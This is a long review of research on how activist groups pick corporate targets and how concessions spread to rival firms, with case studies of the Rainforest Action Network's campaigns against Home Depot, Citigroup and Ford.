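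Bartley and Child tested whether a company's social responsibility affected its chance of being targeted, using two indicators: whether it had a charitable foundation, and whether it belonged to the Domini 400, a share index of companies that a research firm judged to have good social and environmental records. After allowing for size, brand and reputation, they found that neither made a statistically significant difference. Activists did like catching out companies that claimed to be virtuous. One said that "hypocrites are far more interesting than mere wrongdoers". Phillips-Van Heusen, a shirt maker, was a useful target over its factory in Guatemala partly because its chief executive sat on the board of Human Rights Watch. But most companies with a virtuous image did not attract this kind of attention.

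Responsibility did matter in combination with other traits. Bartley and Child ran a second analysis of 120 of the companies, using a method that looks for combinations of traits instead of estimating the effect of each one separately. It scores each combination from 0 to 1 for how reliably it goes with being a major target. Large companies with a prominent brand, a good business reputation, a foundation and a place in the Domini 400 scored 0.93. In Ohio State University's *Study Finds Why Some Firms are “Named and Shamed” by Activists* (2014), Bartley said that companies with size, brand and reputation together were "nearly guaranteed to be a target of activism". Activists passed over a few large companies that had a foundation or a place in the index but no prominent brand. A good record may have given these companies some protection, though there are too few cases to be sure.

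### Good firms as targets

In *Good Firms, Good Targets*, King and McDonnell (2015) used data on boycotts of American companies to test whether a good reputation protects a company when something goes wrong or attracts activists. The chapter's catalogue record dates the data to 1990–2005. They found evidence that a good reputation attracts activists. Companies with better reputations were more likely to face a boycott, and so were companies that had recently publicised their good works.

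Researchers offer two explanations for why activists target reputable companies. A company that presents itself as responsible raises expectations, so any lapse is more noticeable and damages its image more. Activists also use companies as a platform to reach the public, and a reputable company is a better platform.

Bartley and Child measured reputation using *Fortune* magazine's survey of executives, directors and analysts, who rated companies on qualities such as management and the use of assets. Sharon Gilad, who reviewed an earlier version of King and McDonnell's chapter for Jotwell, a journal of short reviews of legal scholarship, argues that the reputation they measure also mostly reflects profitability and commercial success. She finds it unsurprising that activists prefer successful companies. These results are therefore better evidence about the market leader than about the careful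 firm.

Only the finding on responsibility claims concerns careful firms, and it was the one that troubled Gilad. King and McDonnell counted the announcements a company made about its social responsibility in the six months before a boycott. Gilad's concern is that if activists punish companies for such activities, irresponsible companies face little pressure to improve. She allows for an explanation more flattering to activists, that announcements are poor evidence of how a company behaves and activists recognize this.

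The announcements may also precede a boycott without causing it. Campaigners often write to a company privately before they go public, as The Humane League does. A company that receives such a letter, or hears that a boycott is likely, has good reason to start advertising its good works. Six months is short enough for this to be a serious concern.

Differences in measurement may explain why Bartley and Child found no separate effect of responsibility. Membership of the Domini 400 reflects an outsider's judgement of a company, whereas an announcement is the company's own claim, which activists can more easily use against it. The period may also matter, since Bartley and Child note that few companies had responsibility programmes in the 1990s. They expected a correlation to appear in the following decade, but mostly because companies were adopting such programmes after activists pressed them.

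### Whether a claim to virtue makes a lapse look worse

King and McDonnell's first explanation holds only if people judge a company's lapses more harshly when it has claimed to be responsible. Experiments can test this more cleanly than boycott records can, because the researcher controls who hears the claim and when.

*Corporate Hypocrisy* (Wagner, Lutz and Weitz, 2009) reports three such experiments with consumers. In the first, participants learned of a company's statement about its social responsibility and of conduct that contradicted it, and they thought the company more hypocritical when the statement came first. The impression of hypocrisy also lowered their opinion of the company and of how responsible it was, enough that making the statement could do a company more harm than good. In the third experiment, a company could limit the damage by preparing people for criticism.

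The result supports the mechanism, with some reservations. The study mainly compared an early claim with a late one, which isn't quite the same as comparing a company that makes claims with one that keeps quiet. Participants also judged the company just after being shown the contradiction, whereas activists have to bring it to the public's attention themselves while the company tells its own side.

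BP's experience suggests that the halo can also be real. Between 2000 and 2008 the company ran its "Beyond Petroleum" campaign, which presented it as a greener oil company. In 2010 its Deepwater Horizon well caused one of the largest oil spills on record. Profit margins at BP petrol stations fell in the following weeks, but fell less in areas where people had seen more of the earlier advertising. Customers seem to have given BP some credit for its green image even after the spill contradicted it.

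These findings can both be true. A company's claim to virtue may give activists and journalists a better story while making ordinary customers slower to leave. If so, an activist who wants headlines would do well to target the company with the good image, and one who needs a boycott to cut sales might do better to target a different one.

### How the choice varies with the type of activist

The studies of boycotts and the study of shareholder resolutions may disagree partly because different kinds of activists organise boycotts and resolutions. Eesley and colleagues found that social movement organisations relied more on protests and boycotts, while religious groups and activist investors relied more on lawsuits and shareholder votes. Protests and boycotts were associated with greater media attention. Lawsuits and shareholder votes got little attention but were associated with a change in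 how risky investors thought the company was.

Eesley and colleagues studied environmental actions against 331 large American firms, going back to 1971, according to strategy+business' *Sorting through Corporate Protest Tactics*. They combined newspaper reports of protests with records of civil lawsuits and shareholder votes, so their sample includes actions that newspapers did not report. They also controlled for each firm's size, reputation and advertising.

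Companies that spent more on research and development faced fewer protests and boycotts but more lawsuits. Companies with a lot of cash attracted protests but comparatively few lawsuits, probably because activists expected to be outspent in court. This partly settles the disagreement about money, because cash makes a company harder to fight in court, as Lenox and Eesley's argument implies, but does not seem to discourage protesters. Publicity from advertising or news coverage raised the chance of both boycotts and shareholder votes.

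The most useful result for choosing a target is that companies that had conceded before were more likely to face protests and boycotts and less likely to face shareholder votes. strategy+business suggests that investors see less need for a vote when a company is cooperative. Shareholders can also withdraw a proposal once the company agrees to talk, so a cooperative company may receive the same demands and settle them before a vote.

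The finding about protests seems to confirm that giving in invites more pressure, which is the hold-up problem in Baron and Diermeier's model. But a company may instead face repeated pressure because it was conspicuous or vulnerable all along.

These findings all concern groups that confront companies. Odziemkowska notes in *Sleeping with the Enemy* that researchers know much less about how cooperative groups, which work with companies on joint projects, choose their partners. The online experiment with fictional advertising firms suggested that cooperative groups favour companies with better records, but its participants were members of the public, not environmental organisations.

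### Easy wins and useful villains

Researchers disagree about whether companies that have given in to activists before are more likely to be targeted. Some conclude that they are, because activists look for easy wins, as Baron and Diermeier's model predicts. Others conclude that activists prefer companies that refuse every demand, because anger at those companies leads people to sign petitions, give money and join protests.

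McDonnell, Soule and King (2017), in *Taking Aim*, argue that activists are most likely to target the companies that have been most receptive or most resistant to past challenges, and least likely to target those in between. They tested this on 300 large firms' dealings with activists over fifteen years.

Neither kind of activist has much reason to target a company in the middle, because it is harder to persuade than the most responsive firms and harder to condemn than the worst offenders. But a mix of activists with opposite preferences doesn't necessarily produce a U-shaped pattern. The figures below are invented and show the number of campaigns per 100 companies of each type.

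| Activists' preferences | Receptive firms | Firms in between | Resistant firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual: seeking easy wins | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Gradual: seeking villains | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| **Gradual: total** | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Sharp: seeking easy wins | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Sharp: seeking villains | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| **Sharp: total** | 12 | 6 | 12 |

If each group's interest declines steadily as companies get further from its ideal target, the two groups' preferences cancel out and the line is flat. A U appears only when each group cares much more about companies at its preferred extreme than about those in the middle. This is plausible for activists seeking easy wins, because in Baron and Diermeier's formula the gain from a campaign rises at an increasing rate with the chance of a concession. It is also plausible for activists seeking villains, if reporters and donors remember only the worst company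 in an industry.

It is much less certain that real companies follow the curve. The abstract of *Taking Aim* argues that they do and describes the test, but it does not report the result or the size of the effect. Eesley and colleagues' findings support half of the curve, since companies that had conceded faced more protests and boycotts. There is only indirect support for the other half, that activists also target resistant companies. Companies with no record of conceding faced more shareholder votes, but this could be because cooperative companies settle before the vote. Rehbein and colleagues found more resolutions at firms with poor social performance, but such firms may still concede readily.

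These results could be combined into a rough U, with protesters targeting companies that concede and investors targeting companies that don't. This differs from the U that McDonnell, Soule and King have in mind, in which resistance attracts activists because it stirs up opposition. Telling the two apart would require counting protests and votes separately and checking whether stubborn companies face more protests than those in the middle.

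Even a clear U in the data could be misleading. Researchers usually test for one by adding a squared term to a regression, but that term can be significant when the curve levels off without turning upwards. If a study scores companies that nobody has challenged as neutral, the dip in the middle may also contain many companies that activists overlook for reasons unrelated to the companies' attitude towards activists. Causation can run backwards at the receptive end, since firms that activists press repeatedly tend to become more receptive. The curve is best treated as a reasonable hypothesis with partial support.

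### What the records leave out

Most of these studies can include only campaigns that somebody reported. Bartley and Child checked how much this matters by comparing their trade-journal data with the *New York Times* and eight other newspapers. The newspapers had covered only a quarter of the targeted companies in 1994 and half in 1996. They missed the most at the beginning of the wave of protest, when activists make their first choices. A study based on newspapers would also tend to find that activists prefer famous companies, because editors prefer to cover them.

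More recent data sets draw instead on what activists themselves publish. *The Role of NGOs in Corporate Governance* (Selmani Herab, 2025) uses more than 30,000 campaigns against American firms between 2011 and 2023, collected by Sigwatch, a British company that tracks the websites and social media of over 12,500 campaigning organisations. That is well over 2,000 campaigns a year, compared with about 35 a year in Lenox and Eesley's sample. The two are not directly comparable, because Sigwatch covers every issue and counts reports and awareness drives as well as protests, but the difference gives some idea of how much activity an older sample of prominent campaigns could miss.

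Sigwatch cannot record what activists never publish, and private talks like the Humane Society's with food companies would hardly appear in any of these sources. This omission probably makes activists seem less interested in responsive companies than they are, because the most responsive companies may settle after a private letter and never appear as targets. Breitinger and Bonardi point out that Baron and Diermeier's model has the same implication, since both sides have reason to settle and avoid the expense of a fight when they can foresee the outcome.

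Bartley and Child's sample was also limited to large, publicly traded American companies, and they said that privately held firms needed separate study. They suspected that size attracts activists in nearly every movement but that the importance of other traits depends on the cause. Activists do well to press shops when customers fear for their own health, as in the campaigns against genetically modified food, but the brand's image matters more when the victims are far away.

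Records of which companies activists targeted cannot show whether they chose well. Activists may favour big brands because big brands give in, or because targeting them brings in donations whatever the outcome, and the data would look the same either way. Repeat targeting is ambiguous too. Bartley and Child found, after controlling for size, brand and reputation, that anti-sweatshop activists were more likely to target a company they had targeted before. The activists may have returned because the company had begun to give in, or because it had refused and they were unwilling to give up.

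## Statistical studies of concessions and their spread to rivals

To judge whether activists choose their targets well, researchers need to know which companies gave in and what their competitors did afterwards. Several researchers have collected data on concessions, but fewer have tracked the competitors. Those data matter because an easy win over one responsive firm achieves much more if the rest of the industry makes the same concession.

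### Which companies give in

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) uses newspaper reports of boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005 to explain why some companies met boycotters' demands and others did not. Boycotts were more likely to succeed when they attracted a lot of media attention, especially if the company had already suffered attacks on its reputation and falling sales. King argues that a boycott threatens things the company values, such as its revenue and reputation, and that press coverage makes the threat serious.

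About a quarter of the boycotts King studied ended in a concession. *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) reports a similar rate in a separate sample, where 22.4 per cent of 210 boycotts of 300 large American firms between 1993 and 2009 won a concession. Baron's guess that most boycotts fail therefore seems right, at least for those that reach the newspapers. Neither sample includes companies that settled after a private letter, so activists may succeed more often than these figures suggest.

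Researchers have found that activists are drawn to companies with good reputations, but King found that the companies that gave in tended to have damaged ones. The two groups can overlap, since an admired company may have just had a scandal, and a famous company attracts the coverage that helps a boycott. Still, activists who target the most admired company in an industry may be choosing one that is strong enough to refuse.

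Amer and Bonardi (2023) point out in *Firms, activist attacks, and the forward-looking management of reputational risks* that the ready cash a company can use to fight a campaign can also pay for the improvements activists want.

A company's response also depends on how much it would lose by conceding, as Baron and Diermeier's model implies. In *Trouble in Store*, Ingram, Yue and Rao (2010) studied Walmart's attempts to open stores between 1998 and 2007. Walmart used its proposals as cheap tests of local opinion and tended to withdraw if people protested, especially when the protests suggested further trouble. But it was more likely to go ahead despite protests when a store would be particularly profitable.

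### How campaigns make companies more responsive

Baron and Diermeier treat a firm's probability of conceding as a fact that activists try to guess. To test whether activists also change that probability, McDonnell and colleagues studied how companies handled shareholder proposals on social issues. A company can agree to a proposal before the vote, let the vote go ahead, or ask the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission for permission to leave the proposal off the ballot.

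The researchers turned each year's responses into a receptivity score. If a company receives V proposals, agrees to P of them and tries to exclude N, its score is

(P² − PN) / V² if P is greater than N

(PN − N²) / V² if N is greater than P

and zero if P and N are equal. A company that agrees to everything scores 1, and one that tries to exclude everything scores −1. A company that receives four proposals, agrees to two, tries to exclude one and allows a vote on the other scores 0.125.

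Receptive, neutral and resistant companies had almost the same average rating for social responsibility, and the correlation between the rating and the receptivity score was −0.01. The ratings came from KLD, a research firm that lists companies' strengths and weaknesses on social issues. About a quarter of the observations had no rating, and McDonnell and colleagues filled the gaps with estimates, so they could have missed a weak relationship. Even so, this is fairly direct evidence that activists should not assume a responsible company will be a responsive one. Resistant companies faced the most boycotts and proposals and neutral ones the fewest, which fits the U-shaped curve proposed in *Taking Aim*, though unchallenged companies may again explain the low numbers for the neutral group.

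Companies that faced more boycotts and shareholder proposals in one year were more likely to publish their first social responsibility report or set up a board committee on social issues the next year. Each additional challenge was associated with about 16 per cent higher odds of a first report and 26 per cent higher odds of a new committee. McDonnell and colleagues think companies take these steps to protect their image. Nike did both in 2001, after years of campaigns against it. McDonnell wrote for the Alliance for Research on Corporate Sustainability that roughly a third of Fortune 500 companies had such a committee.

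A report or committee can change how a company treats activists even if the company created it for show. A report gives outsiders facts to use against the company, and a committee makes particular directors accountable for what goes wrong. To test this, McDonnell and colleagues matched 121 cases in which a company took one of these steps with similar companies that seemed about as likely to do so but did not. From the year before adoption to the year after, the adopters' receptivity to activists rose by 0.23 relative to the other companies'. The gap was about the same size four years after adoption.

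Most of the gap opened because the comparison companies became less receptive. Their scores fell by about 0.15, while the adopters' rose by less than 0.1. Reports and committees may therefore do more to keep a company from becoming less receptive than to make it more receptive. The adopters agreed to more of what activists asked for, but their social responsibility ratings did not improve relative to the other companies'.

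Earlier activists therefore created some of the responsiveness that activists look for in a target. One group's easy win may have depended on another group's hard campaign, and a campaign may be worth running even if the company refuses its demands. In Baron and Diermeier's example, a firm with a 0.2 probability of conceding offers activists a gain of 0.0625. If a lost campaign raised that probability to 0.4, the next campaign would offer a gain of 0.17. But that gain goes to whichever group runs the next campaign, so groups that count only their own victories will press too many firms that are already responsive and too few that a campaign might make responsive.

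By contrast, Colorado State University's *Research identifies tactics for successful activist campaigns* reports that firms that had dealt with activists before and adapted their practices seemed harder to influence, as did franchises and other loosely organised companies. Both findings could be right, because a company that has been through several campaigns may be readier to talk but have only expensive changes left to make. It might accept a shareholder's proposal and still refuse a more expensive demand from boycotters.

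### Rivals that improve without being attacked

Amer and Bonardi studied whether companies improve after activists attack another company in their industry. They used yearly environmental scores, from 0 to 100, for 2001 to 2011, covering the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange at the end of 2012. Their data on attacks came from a database kept by the Ethical Consumer Research Association, a British campaigning group, which covers boycott calls, campaign launches and critical reports. They controlled for attacks on the company itself to avoid mistaking a target's response for a rival's.

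Two years after an attack on a rival, companies had improved by an average of about 1.7 points for each rival attacked. The result was weaker when Amer and Bonardi recorded only whether activists had attacked any rival. They then divided each industry into thirds by environmental performance. The table gives the results, with the ranges for the top and bottom thirds calculated from the published standard errors.

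| Position in industry | Companies | Likelihood of being attacked (bottom third = 1) | Change in score two years after an attack on a rival | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom third | 50 | 1 | +1.0 | −3.4 to +5.4 |
| Middle third | 86 | 2.2 | +5.8 | +1.9 to +9.7 |
| Top third | 100 | 4.1 | −0.05 | −3.8 to +3.7 |

Amer and Bonardi had predicted this pattern. Improving can protect a company's reputation, but it can also make the company a more tempting target. Starbucks's managers similarly feared in 2000 that giving in to Global Exchange would mark them as an easy target for other groups. A laggard gets little protection from improving because people doubt its sudden concern for the environment. A leader already has about as much goodwill as it can get, and any further improvement draws attention to it. Companies in the middle have the most to gain.

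The evidence that leaders respond less than middling companies is stronger than the evidence that laggards also respond less. The bottom third contains only 50 companies, and its range overlaps with the middle third's, so some laggards may have improved too. Because that improvement is uncertain, activists who want to raise the worst standards in an industry may have to press the worst companies directly.

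The rivals in this study responded to an attack on another company, whether or not that company conceded. Amer and Bonardi considered whether the rivals were copying a target that had changed its practices. If so, the target should have improved before its rivals, but the data did not show that order. If Amer and Bonardi are right, a campaign can improve an industry even when its target refuses to concede, and the target's willingness to concede matters less than in Baron and Diermeier's model.

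The scores cover a company's environmental practices as a whole, so a company that sees a rival attacked over plastic packaging might raise its score by saving energy, which would not help the campaign against packaging. The sample also includes only large listed companies, so it provides no evidence on whether small firms follow big ones. Amer and Bonardi do cite earlier studies in which companies responded to shareholder activism, boycotts, bad press or online protest against others in their industry.

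### What Target learned from protests against Walmart

A direct rival may also conclude that a campaign does not concern it. Yue, Rao and Ingram (2013), in *Information Spillovers from Protests against Corporations*, studied how the discount retailer Target responded to protests against its larger competitor, Walmart. Between 1998 and 2008 Walmart proposed 2,049 new stores in the United States, met protests over 805 and opened 1,234. Target proposed 1,110, met protests over 74 and opened 1,046. The press attributed the difference to Target's better image, but Target's pay was similar to Walmart's and it opposed unions just as firmly. Yue and colleagues suspected that Target also had an advantage because it usually arrived second and could learn from Walmart's trouble.

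One study examined whether Target proposed a store in a given town, taking into account protests against Walmart within 15 miles over the previous three years. The researchers expected Target to learn more about its future customers from protests by local residents and merchants than from protests backed by unions, which opposed Walmart everywhere. They also expected complaints about Walmart in particular to encourage Target to enter a town, and complaints about all large chain stores to discourage it. Target would rely on these signals most in places where it had no experience of its own.

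Yue and colleagues report broad support for these arguments. However, their baseline results, which do not separate the kinds of protest, show that Target proposed more stores in places where Walmart had faced a higher rate of protest and had withdrawn more often. A rival may see a concession as an opportunity. When Walmart gave up on a town, Target could hope to win the customers there.

The study is about where companies open stores, which is quite different from how they treat hens or workers, but it suggests a drawback to campaigning against the worst offender. If activists say that a company is uniquely bad, its competitors can reasonably conclude that they are safe, and may even gain its customers. A campaign meant to spread has to attack a practice that the target shares with its rivals. Yue and colleagues' results also suggest that rivals may discount a campaign run by a national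 organisation with a long-standing quarrel with the target.

### The Russell Athletic campaign

In 2009 United Students Against Sweatshops, an American student group, campaigned against the clothing maker Russell Athletic, which had closed a factory in Honduras after an attempt to unionise its 1,300 workers. The market campaign targeted universities that were Russell's biggest institutional customers. More than 75 major universities, many of which had not been targets themselves, pledged to cut ties with the company if it did not reopen the factory. Russell conceded within a year.

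Briscoe, Gupta and Anner (2015), in *Social Activism and Practice Diffusion*, investigated why universities had joined in dropping Russell. As they explain in *For activists disruption gains attention but education changes minds* (2016), the students began with protests and sit-ins, expecting other universities to give way to avoid the same treatment. A few of the universities they disrupted dropped Russell, but others did not follow, and administrators there told the researchers that universities should not cave in to intimidation.

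The students then brought workers from the closed factory to speak on only some campuses. This persuaded both the universities the workers visited and others they didn't. Briscoe and colleagues conclude that a concession gives other organisations reason to think the demand is right if it was won by evidence, but not if it was won by disruption.

However, the disruption came first, and the researchers accept that it may have drawn the attention that the workers' tour later used. The administrators' explanations may also be incomplete, since few people would tell an interviewer that they changed a policy for fear of a sit-in. Universities are also a favourable case for spread because they were Russell's customers. They could buy sweatshirts from someone else, and a university that cut ties did not lose business to one that had not. A carmaker or timber company that follows a competitor's concession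 may face much higher costs.

Amer and Bonardi's results seem to show that fear leads rivals to change, while Briscoe and colleagues found that it did not. The difference may be that Amer and Bonardi measured gradual improvement over two years, of whatever kind a company chose, whereas the universities in the other study had to take a particular public step, which would have looked like surrender if they took it under threat. A threat may be enough to make rivals improve their practices, but they may need evidence that the activists' exact demand is reasonable before they adopt it.

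### Leaders, minor firms and careful firms

No study seems to have directly compared how far a concession spreads from a market leader, a minor company and a company that was already careful. The closest check in these studies is by Amer and Bonardi, who report in a note that rivals improved after an attack whatever the attacked company's size or environmental rank. They give no figures, so the effect could have been larger for some targets than for others. If it was about the same for all, spread would give activists no reason to prefer one target over another, and they could choose the firm most likely to concede.

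*The Nixon-in-China Effect* (2008), by Forrest Briscoe and Sean Safford, traces how large American companies came to offer benefits to employees' same-sex partners. It concludes that the practice entered the mainstream when companies known for resisting activists adopted it. The title refers to the idea that only a president with Richard Nixon's anti-communist record could have opened relations with China. The study sorts companies by how they had dealt with activists, not by size or conduct, so it does not settle whether market leaders have more influence than careful firms. But it suggests that the concessions that are easiest to win may do the least to persuade other companies.

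That would be a serious drawback of choosing responsive targets. Researchers have not yet measured how many rivals follow each kind of firm, so activists who justify their choice of target by the expected spread are guessing.

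## Environmental campaigns: Home Depot, Citigroup, Ford and ExxonMobil

Histories of single campaigns often show why activists picked a company and what they tried next when it refused, which statistics on concessions rarely record. The Rainforest Action Network (RAN) is a good subject because one small group pressed retailers, banks and a carmaker within about ten years, using much the same tactics. In 2001, other groups began a boycott of ExxonMobil, which they considered the worst offender.

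### Home Depot and the timber trade

RAN set out its plan for a campaign against old-growth wood in October 1997. By then the copy-shop chain Kinko's and the manufacturer 3M had begun to phase the wood out, which is partly why Kinko's was an easy win. In the plan, reprinted by the World Rainforest Movement (1997), RAN explained why it would concentrate on Home Depot, a chain of home-improvement stores. Home Depot sold more old-growth wood than any other retailer in the world, and both the public and the timber trade watched what it did. It also continued to profess a commitment to the environment after breaking promises about tropical timber, so RAN could quote the market leader's own words against it.

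Baron and Diermeier add that Home Depot had a strong brand and was the fastest-growing company in its industry. Its growth made it vulnerable because an expanding chain needs local permission to build. Fortune's *The Mosquito In The Tent* (2004) describes how RAN's supporters testified against new stores at council and zoning meetings and picketed the openings. An insider gave them the code to the stores' intercom, and they used it to tell shoppers that the wood in aisle 13 came from the heart of the Amazon. Home Depot could not deny selling wood from endangered forests because it did not know where its wood came from.

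In August 1999, after more than a year of protests, Home Depot's chief executive promised to stop selling wood from endangered areas by the end of 2002. Trillium Asset Management, an investment firm, had also filed a shareholder resolution with the same aim, which won 11 per cent of the vote three months before the announcement. Ron Jarvis, who oversaw Home Depot's wood purchasing, later told Fortune that the Rainforest Action Network had not changed the company's path but had brought the issue to senior managers' attention very quickly. Companies have a motive to say this, since admitting that pressure worked would invite more of it, while activists have a motive to claim credit. The promise followed the protests, but the record cannot establish how long it would have taken without them.

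Lowe's, the second-largest chain, gave way without a public fight. RAN had data showing that women made most decisions about remodelling homes, and knew they sympathised with its cause more than men did. Lowe's courted women with wider aisles and brighter lighting, so RAN designed advertisements for them, but the chain agreed before any had run. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Good wood' labeling*, Lowe's and the furniture retailer IKEA had both signed up within a year of Home Depot's promise. Lowe's new policy included an immediate ban on wood from the Great Bear Rainforest in British Columbia, as GRRN's *Forests Victory with Lowe's* reports, whereas Home Depot had given itself more than three years to change.

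The timber company Boise Cascade was much more stubborn. It accused RAN of pursuing a "lawless, radical agenda" and wrote to the group's major donors urging them to stop giving. RAN pressured Boise's customers instead, and several of them, including Kinko's, the clothing companies L.L. Bean and Patagonia, and the University of Texas, cancelled all or part of their contracts. This took time even with a willing customer. Kinko's had begun phasing out old growth by 1997, but Boise had only recently lost the Kinko's contract according to a news report that gbarry (2002) circulated by e-mail in June.

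Lowe's then helped to end the dispute. It was a major customer of Boise and wanted to keep its own promise not to use old-growth wood, so its chief executive called Boise's chief executive, and the company mediated between Boise and RAN. Boise agreed in 2003 to stop buying wood from endangered forests. Because Lowe's had already conceded to activists, it had a reason to want its supplier to concede too. The statistical studies would probably miss concessions that spread in this way.

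Boise said that giving up old growth was not much of a sacrifice. According to Notre Dame News' *Timber company reduces cutting of old growth trees*, the company put old growth at less than 1 per cent of its business, mostly because so few of these trees were left. If that is right, Boise spent three years resisting a change that would have cost it little. RAN could get round such resistance by pressing a company's customers. It also used this method against Boise's competitor Weyerhaeuser, and the grocery chain Trader Joe's eventually agreed to stop buying Weyerhaeuser's paper products.

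According to Baron and Diermeier, RAN campaigned for eight years against Mitsubishi Electric and Mitsubishi Motors over tropical rainforests, although it was clear early on that the companies were unlikely to change much. They suggest that this persistence helped RAN's reputation for commitment. If so, the Mitsubishi campaign may have made Home Depot and Lowe's easier to influence.

### Citigroup and its rivals

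The Home Depot campaign gave RAN a template, which Fortune summarises as targeting an industry leader and then pressing its competitors to follow. RAN applied it to banks in April 2000. Citigroup was the world's largest provider of project finance (loans for particular ventures such as mines and pipelines), and some of the projects it financed damaged forests. It also issued credit cards, so the public could easily take part. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Rainforest Action Network defends forests, climate against Citigroup, 2000-2004*, RAN chose Citigroup because it was influential, had ties to harmful projects and depended on its public image.

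For two years, Citigroup's staff were willing to talk but decided nothing. RAN asked students and other customers to cut up their Citi cards, and says that about 20,000 people did. The campaign's manager, Ilyse Hogue, thought it began to make progress only in the summer of 2002. By then, critics were attacking Citigroup for its part in the Enron scandal and for the research of its analyst Jack Grubman (Baron and Yurday, 2004, *Anatomy of a Corporate Campaign Rainforest Action Network and Citigroup (C)*). Hogue said that RAN was also at its most effective then, with a base of activists who knew the issue. Because the outside criticism coincided with RAN's peak, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

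RAN also targeted Citigroup's chief executive, Sandy Weill, personally. Activists canvassed his home town and protested when he spoke at his old university, Cornell, in April 2003. RAN aired television advertisements in which celebrities cut up their cards. According to In These Times' *A Green Peace*, Citigroup approached RAN on 11 April, four days before the company's annual shareholder meeting. The two sides agreed a ceasefire, and in January 2004 Citigroup published an environmental policy in which it promised not to finance projects that degrade critical natural habitats and to report on the greenhouse gas emissions of the power projects it financed.

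The scandals cannot have been RAN's reason for choosing Citigroup, because the campaign began two years before they became public. RAN picked a large and visible bank, and the scandals later made it responsive. A Wall Street Journal commentator quoted by Baron and Diermeier thought that the big banks gave in because three years of scandal had left them without the courage or credibility to stand up to RAN. An activist group that can sustain a campaign for years may do well to choose a target for its importance and wait for it to get into trouble, though RAN could do this with very few companies at a time.

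After Citigroup gave in, its new chief executive, Charles Prince, offered to call the next two banks on RAN's list, Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, and press them to do the same. RAN accepted. Baron and Diermeier think Prince made the offer because conceding would cost Citigroup less if its rivals turned down the same loans. Citigroup described its motives differently, though both explanations may be true. Pam Flaherty, the senior vice president who dealt with RAN, said that many of the bank's interests were aligned with the environmentalists' because it wanted to finance projects that avoided delays and problems.

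The first bank to concede might even fare better than later targets. Baron and Diermeier note that success with one target can bring in donations that fund a stronger campaign against the next, and that RAN asks each successive target to do more than the last. In May 2004, Bank of America announced guidelines that, according to Fortune, went beyond Citigroup's.

Citigroup held out for three years, Bank of America then conceded at once, and JP Morgan Chase held out for one year. This sequence does not prove that a leader's concession makes rivals easier to move. RAN pressed only three banks, each once and in a fixed order, so the effect of coming later cannot be separated from differences between the banks. Bank of America had seen Citigroup concede and had recent evidence that RAN would not go away. But it may also have been more responsive than Citigroup from the start, in which case RAN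 could have won its first concession in 2000 by beginning there. JP Morgan Chase had seen two banks concede and still took a year.

Banks that RAN was not pressing also made commitments. Shortly after the ceasefire, ten banks including Citigroup adopted the Equator Principles, voluntary guidelines for projects costing $50 million or more in developing countries. Citigroup and three others had drawn them up during the campaign. Citigroup's own 2004 policy went further, so the other banks committed to less than Citigroup did.

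In March 2011 RAN complained that Citigroup was not keeping its public promise and had raised $34 billion for the coal and oil industry in the previous year. The figure comes from a campaign group with an interest in the dispute, and it does not show whether the loans broke any clause of the 2004 policy. But the complaint does show that RAN no longer thought its best-known win over a bank was enough.

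### Ford

In 2003 RAN and the activist group Global Exchange launched a campaign called Jumpstart Ford. General Motors had opposed climate measures more strongly, but RAN preferred Ford because it had one prominent brand, low average fuel economy and an environmentalist chairman and chief executive, Bill Ford. Baron and Diermeier give a fourth reason, that other groups, including the Bluewater Network and the Sierra Club, were already pressing Ford and would add to RAN's pressure.

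In public, the campaigners cited only Ford's poor fuel economy. Jump Start Ford's *Ford Renegs on Hybrid Car Promise* (2006) says they targeted Ford because a federal agency ranked its vehicles' fuel economy the worst among major American carmakers. A campaign can choose a firm because it looks responsive but justify the choice to supporters by citing the firm's bad conduct. Researchers who rely on campaigners' public statements will therefore tend to overestimate how often campaigns choose a firm because it is the worst offender.

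In July 2000, before the campaign, Ford pledged to improve the fuel economy of its sport utility vehicles (SUVs) by 25 per cent, or about five miles per gallon, by 2005. General Motors quickly vowed to beat that, according to Work Truck's *Ford Drops Ambitious Fuel Economy Goal* (2003), and the environmental magazine Grist reported that Chrysler followed too. The industry was thus following a sympathetic firm without any campaign. In April 2003 Ford abandoned the pledge, citing financial constraints, and Grist expected the retreat to affect the others as well.

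The same thing happened with hybrid cars. In September 2005 Bill Ford promised to build 250,000 a year by 2010. Nine months later he told employees that the company would put more emphasis on other fuels such as ethanol and diesel. Autoblog's *Bill Ford eats his words* (2006) notes that engineers and others in the company seriously doubted the target when he announced it. In September 2006 Ford hired Alan Mulally from Boeing to replace Bill Ford as chief executive. The campaign's directors said at the time that Bill Ford "had a knack for saying the right thing" but that the company needed someone willing to act.

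RAN had correctly judged that Bill Ford was sympathetic. But it was asking for an average of 50 miles per gallon by 2010 and an end to the internal combustion engine by 2020, and Ford had just failed to raise the fuel economy of its SUVs by five miles per gallon. Like most carmakers, Ford made its highest profits on SUVs and pickup trucks, and it had lost money in 2001. The Auto Channel's *Ford Doesn't Plan Many New 'Green' Initiatives* (2002) describes Ford struggling to reconcile its chairman's ideals with its business problems a year before RAN's campaign began. Fortune reported in 2004 that carmakers were losing thousands of dollars on every hybrid. In Baron and Diermeier's terms, the probability of a concession was high, but its high cost outweighed that.

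Environmentalists disputed the cost. Long (2003), in *The Broken Promise of Bill Ford Jr*, argued that a more fuel-efficient and equally safe SUV would cost about $900 more but save $3,100 in fuel over ten years, so better mileage need not hurt the industry's profits. But the savings would go to the driver, and petrol was cheap. Ford would have had to persuade buyers to pay the extra $900 while its competitors charged less.

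The campaign does not seem to have produced an agreement between Ford and RAN. The campaigners later added General Motors and Toyota as targets, saying they could not exempt even Toyota, and renamed the campaign Freedom From Oil. In WardsAuto's *Green Groups Target Toyota Tundra*, a Ford spokeswoman said the company would just keep doing what it had been doing.

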